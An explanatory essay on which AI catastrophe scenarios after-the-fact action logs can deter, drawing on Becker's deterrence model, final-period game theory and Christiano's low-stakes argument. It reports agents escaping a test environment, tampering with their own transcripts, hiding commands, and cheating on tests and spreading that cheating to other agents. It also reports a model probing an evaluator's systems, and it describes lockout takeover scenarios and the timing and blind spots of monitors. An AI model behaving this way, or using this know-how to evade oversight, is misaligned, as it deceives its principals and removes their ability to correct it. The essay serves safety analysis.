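# Which AI catastrophe scenarios can after-the-fact records still deter?

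## Logs, punishment and the final-period problem

An action log is a stored record of what an AI agent did, which people or other AI systems can read afterwards. An AI agent here means a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages, editing files, running code and paying bills, for a person or organization called its principal. Logs protect principals in two ways. Someone who reads a log can correct the agent by stopping, retraining or replacing it. Logs can also deter misconduct, because an agent that expects its log to be read may behave well to avoid a penalty. An old argument from game theory implies that deterrence fails when the misconduct would leave no one able to punish it, and several of the most feared AI catastrophes seem to be of this kind.

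Suppose AI agents do most of the work in a firm. One agent handles purchasing and diverts a little money every day to a purpose of its own. Another runs the firm's computer systems and plans a single act that would lock out every human who could switch it off. Both are deviations, meaning actions against what the principals want, and the log records both. The purchasing agent has to keep operating day after day with the evidence against it on file. If the systems agent's plan works, nobody will be left who can use the record, however complete it is. How much does that difference matter, and which of the feared catastrophes resemble which agent?

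### Reading afterwards and blocking beforehand

A useful log records, for each action, the time, which agent took it, the instruction the agent was following, the full action (the command, the payment or the text of the message) and the result. For the purchasing agent, that means each payment, the supplier and the request the payment supposedly met. Weeks later, an auditor can compare these records with deliveries and find the invoices for goods that never arrived.

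A spending limit, or a reviewer who must approve each order, can stop a bad order before the money leaves, so it doesn't depend on the agent fearing punishment and works as well on the agent's last day as on its first. But these checks happen on the spot, often with little context, and every false alarm delays honest work. An auditor with a log can take a week, compare many agents and look at how things turned out, but by then the act is already done. A log therefore protects the principals from the act it records only if the agent expected the audit and cared about it.

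### When punishment deters

The standard account of how such an expectation works comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first printed in 1968. Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

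where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed as a sum of money, Y the income from the offence (psychic income included) and U the offender's utility function. For someone indifferent to risk, this shrinks to Y − pf. Write G for what the offence brings over and above the best honest alternative, and L for the loss that the punishment inflicts, and the condition for deterrence becomes

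pL > G.

Suppose the purchasing agent can divert 100 dollars a day. Auditors trace any given day's theft with a probability of 2 per cent, and if they do, the firm shuts down a project that the agent values at 10,000 dollars. The expected penalty is 200 dollars, and the agent leaves the money alone. Now the firm cuts its audits, and the chance of detection falls to one in 200. The expected penalty is 50 dollars and the theft pays. To restore deterrence at that level of auditing, the firm would need a penalty above 20,000 dollars. (In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even when caught. If the firm takes the money back, the condition loosens to pL > (1 − p)G, which at these odds changes almost nothing.)

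Becker remarked that if deterrence were the only aim, a state could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1, set the punishment, f, above the gain, and reduce offences almost at will. But police, courts and prisons cost too much for that. The economic case for logging AI agents is that software can record every action and other software can read every entry, so a high p costs far less than it does with burglars. Becker's model also has a variable for everything else that influences an offender, including willingness to break the law. More "law-abidingness" from education lowers the number of offences at any given p and f, and training might do the same for an AI agent.

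The systems agent breaks the inequality from the other side. Give the firm a flawless log and set p at 1. L is whatever the principals can still do to the agent after the act, and after a successful lockout they can do nothing. One times zero does not exceed any positive gain, and better logging cannot help, because logging only ever raised p. (An attempt that might fail is a different sum, since a failed rebel remains punishable. Records can also fail for duller reasons, such as forgery or an auditor who never looks.)

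### The last round

Game theorists encountered the final-period problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose they play exactly twice, and both know this.

In round two, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. No later round could make up for the loss from cooperating, so both defect. The only reason to cooperate in round one would be to get better treatment in round two, but both players already know that they will defect then, so they defect in round one too. Each ends with 0, when cooperating in both rounds would have given each of them 2.

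The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to a game of any known length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry states that if rational players know there will be n rounds, permanent defection by both is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means it is the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach.

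Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978 applies the argument to the punisher. A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt the rival but cost the chain more than sharing the market. The chain would like to fight early to warn later rivals. In the twentieth town there are no rivals left to warn, so it shares. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would warn nobody, and the same reasoning removes the threat in each earlier town, back to the first.

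This version shows when a known end would weaken deterrence in earlier rounds. The chain's threat fails because fighting loses money and is worthwhile only if it deters later rivals. A firm is in the same position if its misbehaving agent also runs the payroll and has no ready substitute. But a firm that catches an agent stealing usually wants to replace it anyway, so the threat is credible even when there is no later misconduct to deter, and the backward induction never starts. For most workplace misconduct, a known end therefore weakens deterrence only in the last round.

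### Why cooperation survives, and for how long

People do not play as backward induction prescribes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no set end, except in the final few rounds. Theorists have looked for weak assumptions that would explain this.

Doubt about when the game ends can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then never again. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − w) in expectation, while defecting earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as good whenever w is at least one third. Much less doubt can be enough. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is possible even if the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and almost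 always know it exactly, provided that this number is not quite common knowledge.

Uncertainty about which round is the last helps principals if the agent does not control when it stops. A firm that plans to retire an agent, for example, can withhold the date. This uncertainty does not help with the systems agent, which chooses when its own last round occurs.

The other assumption is doubt about the opponent. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) let one player believe, with a small probability δ, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The first time a rational opponent defects against a cooperating partner, it reveals that it isn't limited to tit-for-tat. Both sides then defect for the rest of the game, and it earns nothing more. So it imitates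 tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain to make this worthwhile. The number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used above and δ at 10 per cent, their formula rules out defection while more than 73 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. A game of a thousand rounds would therefore have at least 927 rounds of cooperation, and the true figure should be higher because the bound is loose. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model directly in an experiment and found that it predicted play well.

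Principals can use this kind of doubt. If an agent suspects that its principals would punish a deviation no matter how much doing so harmed them, even principals who would rather not punish have reason to maintain that impression.

The result is fragile. Kreps and colleagues also tried a milder doubt, in which a player might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one side is uncertain about the other, both players again defect in every round. If both are uncertain, cooperation can occur but isn't guaranteed. Reputation can sustain cooperation in earlier rounds, but in every version a rational player with the ordinary payoffs still defects in the last round, because reputation is worthless after it.

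AI models have also played these games, with different results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in ten-round games with a known end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then fell to zero in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started at close to 100 per cent and still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, compared with a typical 10 to 20 per cent for human players. The study attributes this to the Claude models treating cooperation as an end in itself. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models showed no last-round drop, apparently because they do not reason backwards from the end.

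The differences between these models matter for the objection to logging, even though a game for points is very different from a seizure of power and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly like the agent the objection assumes, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than half the time. The small models' good conduct is the least reassuring of the three results, since it may last only until a model is capable enough to notice which round is the last.

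### Directors on their way out

Company law has dealt with a human version of this for decades, under the name of the last-period problem. *Revisiting Revlon* (White-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a neighbour who borrows a lawnmower and has less reason to return it in good condition if he is moving away next week than if he hopes to borrow it again. Directors of a company that is about to be taken over are in a similar position. They will probably lose their posts when the sale closes, so the threat of dismissal no longer deters them and their reputation with future employers matters less to them. In *Reis v Hazelett Strip-Casting* (2011), the Delaware Court of Chancery, a leading American court for company disputes, observed that for managers in their final period "market consequences have less traction".

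In the case that gave White-Smith's article its title, for example, Revlon's board faced a hostile bid from Ronald Perelman and accepted a friendlier buyer's offer, although Perelman was offering more cash. The chief executive disliked Perelman, and the directors worried about lawsuits from the company's noteholders. Neither motive is especially wicked. Griffith (2003), in *Deal Protection Provisions in the Last Period of Play*, argued that such last-period concerns underlie a series of Delaware merger rulings, and that ordinary biases do more harm once the usual restraints are gone.

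Delaware responded by strengthening court review, which could still restrain directors. Judges normally presume that directors acted properly, but when a company is up for sale, the directors may have to show that they acted reasonably to get the best value, a standard called enhanced scrutiny. This is possible because directors still answer to the courts after a sale ends their relationship with the shareholders. Perelman also sued before the sale went through, so the court could block the deal as well as judge it.

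The prospect of a future job can also deter misconduct at the end of the current one. Schwartz's *Finite Ventures* gives the example of private equity funds, which usually close after ten years. Their managers mostly want to raise another fund, and investors judge them on the last one, which discourages the final-period misconduct that a fixed end date would otherwise invite. Managers with no next job in prospect lack this incentive. Schwartz's example is a failing bank whose managers bet its assets on a long shot while depositors carry the risk.

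So for people, a last period nearly always ends only some penalties. But the systems agent's plan, if it succeeded completely, would remove the employer, the courts and the future investors at once.

### The objection in steps

The final period, in the sense that matters for AI agents, is the last stage at which an agent acts before it passes beyond every penalty. Set out step by step, the final-period objection to logging runs:

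1. A log does not stop the action it records. It can influence an agent's choice only through the penalty that the agent expects once someone reads it.
2. An agent refrains from a deviation only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain: pL > G.
3. A penalty counts towards L only if the principals still have reach, the power to impose it, when they come to act on the record.
4. Some deviations, if they succeed, end that reach before anyone can act on the record.
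5. An agent can recognise such a deviation in advance, expects it to succeed, and stands to gain from it.

Conclusion: no log, however complete, deters the agent from that deviation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Premise 2 describes an agent with no scruples, and the experiments suggest that this description fits some AI models much better than others. Premise 4 depends on practical facts, mainly how quickly principals respond and how much is outside the agent's control. Premise 5 requires a confidence that an agent considering a takeover may not have.

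The conclusion also applies only to the one act that puts the systems agent beyond its principals' reach. The agent would probably have to collect passwords and test its permissions for some time beforehand, and each of those steps goes into a log that people can still read and act on.

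## What must hold for a record to deter

Those early entries will restrain the systems agent only if several things are true at once. A record deters an agent from a deviation when the agent expects all five of these conditions to hold:

1. Recording: the log captures the deviation, and the entry survives until someone reads it.
2. Recognition: the reader sees that the entry shows a deviation.
3. Reach: the principals can still impose a penalty when they react.
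4. Hold: the penalty touches something the agent values.
5. Size: the expected penalty exceeds the gain, which is Becker's pL > G.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Recording partly failed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. Some agents worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale.

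Two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had the evidence but failed to recognise its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a test run whose agents were using a software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent's own explanations can also mislead a reader. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule, and classified 6,743 violations. The model mentioned the rule it was breaking in 96 per cent of them. In the other 4 per cent, it recommended the forbidden supplier on price, quality or delivery alone, so anyone reading only the explanation would have seen an ordinary purchase.

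The systems agent ended its principals' reach by locking them out, but principals can also lose reach without any misconduct by the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their owner dies or loses the keys that control them. Nobody watches such an agent or can correct it.

A record can deter an AI only if the prospect of punishment makes it behave better. That did not happen in an experiment from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, in which players contribute tokens and, in one version, can punish each other. Among humans, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among the AI models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, with no gain in cooperation at any model size tested. These were small models, and more capable ones may respond differently.

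The purchasing experiment also shows that a small penalty can deter less than no stated penalty. The cheapest supplier charged 2,800 dollars and the cheapest one that met the rule charged 5,200, so obeying cost 2,400 dollars. When the instructions said only that the rule required a certified supplier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, it obeyed 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of 7,200 dollars, it obeyed every time again. Becker's condition predicts the last two results, because an uncertain fine of 2,400 dollars is worth less than the 2,400 saved, and a fine of 7,200 dollars is worth more once the chance of paying it passes one in three. It does not predict the perfect compliance when no fine was mentioned. The small fine apparently led the model to treat the rule as a price rather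 than a prohibition. The effect is far from universal, since five of the twelve models obeyed every time under the same small fine.

The final-period objection is only that the principals can no longer reach the agent by the time they react. It applies even if the log is flawless, its reader is attentive and the agent has something to lose. If the principals can't reach the agent, the size condition fails too, but only as a result.

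Even a highly capable agent can be deterred if it cannot evade punishment. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligent system that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. Humans cannot prevent the theft, but they can punish it afterwards. If punishing theft leaves them better off than tolerating it, the threat is credible and the system buys its zinc. The result assumes that the system cannot evade the sanction. However, being able to punish an agent is not enough to deter it. The purchasing agent never leaves the firm's reach, but it may still steal if nobody recognises the false invoices or if the penalty does not matter to it.

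### The timing test

Whether a penalty can still reach whoever deviated depends largely on time. The window is the time from the first recorded step of a deviation until a penalty can no longer reach them. The response lag is the time from that step to an effective reaction, including the time it takes anyone to notice. A record can lead to a penalty only if the response lag is shorter than the window.

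In the Hugging Face attack, agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised program container to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, its staff began containment on 20 July, and they stopped the model mainly responsible on 25 July. The agents never got beyond OpenAI's reach. If control of those clusters had been enough to put them beyond it, the window would have been under 13 hours. The lag before containment began was about nine days, roughly sixteen times as long.

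Faster review is of limited help if it starts only after an agent's session ends. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI has a monitor that examines its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of that year's incidents, covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises, and in each a single copy of the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the longer sessions, an agent could finish a 13-hour escalation before the review started. When an escalation takes only hours, principals have to read the log while the agent is still working, and someone has to be ready to act on what they find.

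If the systems agent takes six months over its preparations, acquiring one password or permission at a time, the firm has 26 weeks to detect it and respond. One of the slower detections in *Deviant Machines* took six weeks. During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote instructions to hide mistakes into the summaries that they carried forward as their working memory filled up, and the monitor that caught this read 20 per cent of samples. If the firm took that long to detect the agent, and two more weeks to decide and revoke the passwords, it would still act with 18 weeks to spare.

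A slow plan gives principals that margin only if someone can tell its early steps from honest work. If five and a half months of entries look like routine maintenance and only the last two weeks look suspicious, the usable window is two weeks, and the same firm is six weeks late.

Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of both times. A firm that can react within an hour does not deter an agent that believes the firm needs a month. A slow firm may still deter an agent that cannot tell how often anyone reads the log.

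### Finding a penalty that has a hold

Lawyers have doubted the hold condition most. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how principals enforce a human agent's duties (dismissal, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation) and finds that each method is hard to apply to AI agents. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Nor would a damaged reputation deter an agent that is insensitive to it. Principals can switch an agent off, but that may be expensive when it does important work, and a capable agent might resist.

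Kolt expects that building the missing motives into AI agents would backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence rather than disloyalty. If a customer-service agent misstates company policy because the question is new to it, threats would not make it more accurate.

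Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply that deterrence needs no humanlike desires. An agent that pursues a goal already adapts to obstacles, and a sanction is another obstacle. Almost every goal requires resources, above all computing power, so taking those away impedes an agent whatever its goal. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, similarly argue from the economics of crime that an AI system can be deterred if it counts sanctions as losses, even if blaming it makes no sense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible sanctions. Designers can lower an agent's reward in training, including for the steps that led up to the offence. Operators can take away its tools, its communication channels or its access to shared memory, or exclude it from dealings with others.

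The purchasing experiment gives this reply to Kolt some support. The company would have paid the fine, and nothing suggests that Gemini 3 Flash was seeking money for itself. It reacted because its instructions told it to keep the company's costs down. But an agent that diverts funds to a purpose of its own has set its principal's goal aside, so a fine on the company would not deter it. Losing its tools or its deployment might, if its purpose depends on future work. The reply therefore works best for agents whose goals extend well beyond the task at hand, and these agents also have the most reason to hide or to resist a shutdown. Kolt's warning about a built-in love of freedom applies to them even if nobody designed them to have one.

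Penalising a behaviour in training changes the model whether or not it expected the penalty. This counts as deterrence only if the model foresees retraining and behaves well to avoid it. Tying the penalty to what a monitor catches also risks favouring misbehaviour that the monitor misses. *Deviant Machines* recommends keeping the monitor's findings out of the reward calculation.

A research project at the Max Planck Institute proposes that developers build a "deterrence formula" into their agents so that the agents take legal penalties into account. The law would punish only people who failed to install the formula or who delegated carelessly. If the formula copies Becker's, it will also fail to deter acts that put the agent beyond punishment. Developers could fix this by making the agent count the harm itself as a penalty, whether or not anyone detects it. The agent would then refrain because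 of its design rather than the log.

### Runs, models and successors

An employee who steals is still the same person when the auditors arrive. With an AI agent, it is less obvious what the penalty should fall on, because it could be the run, the model or the model's successors. A run is one copy of a model working on one task, from its first instruction to its last output. The model is the set of trained numbers, called weights, that all its runs share. Its successors are the later models that the developer trains to replace it.

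A sanction deters only if it falls on whatever shares the goal behind the act, which may be a single run, every run of a model, or a group of agents built on several models. By the time an auditor finds a theft, the run that committed it may have ended. The firm can still retrain the model or stop using it, but the consequences fall on later runs. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain her. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty.

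A run that is about to end has its own final period, even if the model stays in service for years. Suppose the purchasing agent is a new run each morning, with no memory of earlier runs and no goals beyond that day. If auditors need a week to trace a payment, they can't penalise the run that made it. The window is one day and the lag is seven, so this small theft fails the timing test just as the lockout does, even though the firm stays in full control throughout.

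It is unclear whether runs care about what happens after they end, and the evidence is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack took part in experiments to gather information for the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. A penalty on one run would do little to deter such an agent, but a penalty on the whole group might deter it considerably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, and says the answer may differ between an orchestrator, which hands out work to other agents, and a sub-agent that exists for a single task.

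Developers already have to guess what a model's goals attach to. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will reassure a model only if its goals attach to the weights. The same uncertainty affects retraining as a threat. A run whose goals extend past its own end has reason to fear that retrained successors will have different goals and not finish what it began, but a run that wants only to complete today's task does not.

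A penalty that comes too late for one agent could still influence another. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* accepts that punishing AI systems might deter in this general way, but concludes that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes outweigh the benefit. Okamoto and colleagues tested a similar effect. When the instructions said only that the environmental rule existed and that fines were small and unlikely, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time. When the instructions added that another company had been fined, it complied 92 per cent of the time. Compliance barely changed for GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant of the twelve models. Publicizing penalties may be an easy way to extend a record's effect from one run to the next, at least for models that weigh costs on their principal's behalf.

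### Correction without fear

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a design for knowledge bases that AI agents write together. Its sanctions range from warnings through limits on activity to suspension and bans. For agents that remember nothing between sessions, it treats these sanctions as containment rather than deterrence. A suspended agent can do no damage, even if the prospect of suspension never affected its behavior.

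This is correction, and it requires only recording, recognition and reach. It does not require hold or size, so Kolt's doubts about fines and prison do not apply to it. It also works after the run that misbehaved has ended, because retraining the model changes how the next run behaves. The firm that starts a new purchasing run every morning cannot deter any of them, but it can have one that does not steal within a week or two of the first theft.

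Correction happens only after the recorded act, whereas successful deterrence prevents it. Principals can therefore rely on correction only if they can tolerate everything that goes wrong before it takes effect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this requirement precise by calling a setting low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much. People then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do grave harm before feedback arrives.

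The formal version uses two quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before training on the latest data takes effect. The product ρk is roughly the damage that can occur before retraining catches up. Over N decisions, the aim is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than an amount proportional to

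ρk√N.

If the shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for simple learning problems, those with convex loss functions. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 50 payments a day, none above 100 dollars, and the firm needs ten days to notice a problem and retrain. The firm could then lose up to 100 dollars (ρ) on each of 500 payments (k), or 50,000 dollars in total. A firm with a turnover of 20 million dollars can absorb that loss. For the systems agent, ρ is the value of the whole firm, so the setting is high-stakes even if k is 1.

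This argument does not depend on what the agent expects. Its behaviour will improve if the feedback is accurate and arrives in time, even if the agent is indifferent to retraining or unaware of it. The argument does assume that retraining can reach the agent, since a setting is low-stakes only if no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. Christiano uses the low-stakes assumption to isolate part of the alignment problem, and does not claim that it describes the real world. Even a low-stakes world can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody recognises as mistakes, if people cannot understand what the systems are doing.

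Deterrence and correction therefore don't always work in the same cases. The prospect of a later penalty cannot deter a run that ends tonight and has no goals beyond that point, but its developer can still correct the model tomorrow. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable and stays within reach of a penalty, correction cannot undo the loss, but the prospect of that penalty might have prevented it.

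## Many small, repeated deviations

The purchasing agent's thefts are one example of small, repeated misconduct that leaves people able to act against the agent afterwards. An agent might also cheat on a task by passing a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. It might put less effort into a project it would rather see fail, or use a little of the firm's computing power for its own purposes. An agent that helps with AI research could drop an awkward data point from one experiment in twenty.

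Complaints about small misconduct by AI agents are already common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 79 per cent caused no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 per cent caused critical or irreversible harm. Nobody verified these reports. Users can also report only what they notice, which may be why 43 per cent of the incidents involve overeager agents and only 1 per cent involve agents that tamper with tests.

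Small acts could add up to a catastrophe in at least two ways. An agent that steals 100 dollars a day would have 30,000 dollars after 300 days, and 10,000 copies of it would have 300 million. Spoiled research may be worse. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research. If a developer has AI agents run thousands of safety tests on its next model, each agent might slightly distort a few results. No single false result would matter much, but together they could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

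### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose auditors have a 1 per cent chance of catching any one act, independently of the others. If p is that chance, the probability that they catch at least one of n acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each act has an independent 1 per cent chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one of 300 acts is noticed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. An agent that never stops is first noticed, on average, at its hundredth act. If a catastrophe needed 1,000 such acts, an agent would complete them all unnoticed about once in 23,000 attempts.

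Those odds do not deter by themselves, because the agent keeps what it gained before the auditors caught it. Suppose the purchasing agent plans to steal 100 dollars a day for 300 days, or until someone stops it. It can expect to complete about 95 thefts, worth 9,500 dollars. Against that it has a 95 per cent chance of suffering a single penalty, L. The plan pays unless L exceeds 10,000 dollars. With g for the gain from one act, the general condition is

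L > g/p.

This is Becker's condition again. The threshold does not depend on the length of the plan, because a longer run of thefts raises the expected takings and the expected penalty in the same proportion.

A complete log can improve on this if the penalty grows with the number of thefts on file. One false invoice gives an auditor reason to search the earlier entries, so each new theft risks exposing all the earlier ones. If the penalty is 200 dollars for every recorded theft, the fiftieth carries a 1 per cent chance of a 10,000-dollar penalty, an expected loss of 100 dollars, which cancels the gain. A calculating agent would stop at about the fiftieth theft, having taken about 5,000 dollars.

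Auditors may also get better at reading old entries. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search for cheating in evaluation records it had collected for other purposes, and people confirmed each successful case. The tool may have missed some cases, but an agent that cheats today cannot know what tools auditors will use to read its log next year.

Repetition helps correction much more than deterrence, because the principals need to catch only one act to stop or retrain the agent. If 1 per cent of acts are detected, the firm loses about 10,000 dollars before the first catch, plus whatever it loses while responding. This is the low-stakes setting described earlier, where mistakes made before correction do little harm.

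All of this assumes that the chance of catching each act is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that the auditors cannot detect the agent's particular trick, and that otherwise they catch each act with a probability of 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of catching any of the 300 acts falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, and more acts would not raise it further. For small deviations, a shared blind spot is a more serious problem than the final period.

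### The value of staying in use

If an agent's goals depend on its continued deployment, principals can penalise it simply by withdrawing it. Suppose staying in use is worth 1 to the agent in each period, and it values a benefit one period away at 0.95 of the same benefit now. Everything it expects from later periods is then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19.

If a deviation carries a 10 per cent chance of detection and withdrawal, the agent loses 1.9 on average, so a deviation worth less than that is not worth the risk. If the chance of detection falls to 1 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.19.

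In a known last period, the agent has no future benefits to lose, so withdrawal deters nothing, however small the gain from deviating. The threshold falls as that period approaches. It is 1.9 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ) for an agent that gets one chance to deviate with k periods still to come, which is about 0.76 with ten periods left and less than 0.1 with one. Unlike the chain store's threat, the threat of withdrawal does not already fail in the first round.

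The figure of 19 also assumes an agent that cares about later periods, which a run with no goals beyond today's task does not.

### What identical copies change

If 300 copies of one model each steal once on Monday, auditors who read the logs that evening have the same 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The principals then learn something about all 300, because the copies share their weights. If the copies also share a goal, the penalty can be the loss of the whole group's future work.

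But the copies may also share a trick that the auditors cannot see. The 300 thefts are then closer to one test of the auditors than to 300 separate tests, and the chance of catching at least one is closer to the 50 per cent in the blind-spot example.

A record can even spread misconduct if other agents read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

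Marking the cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Honest agents did better by posting warnings that named the faulty test and the rule. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

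These results seem to conflict with those of Okamoto and colleagues, where news of another company's fine made one model far more compliant. The likely reason is that Vaid's agents saw a working way to cheat and a rejection with no further penalty, while honest code failed the faulty test anyway. Principals who publicise a punishment should therefore probably leave out the offender's method. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is uncertain how far this applies to other work.

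### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

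| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order near the top could easily change. But the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to sampling error.

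Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that completes 300 similar tasks has a 91 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Collecting evidence against an agent that rarely cheats also takes longer. GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 37,500 runs to commit the 300 acts in the earlier calculation, while Gemini 3.8 Flash would need fewer than 500.

AISI found cheating in every model it checked during its hacking tests, where the rules limit which systems a model may attack. An automated monitor read the full record of each run. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The rates were 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some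 attempts.

In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept going, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI's results also show why a log has to record actions as well as explanations. When the researchers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal. If so, developers may be able to reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

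### Whether penalties in training teach honesty

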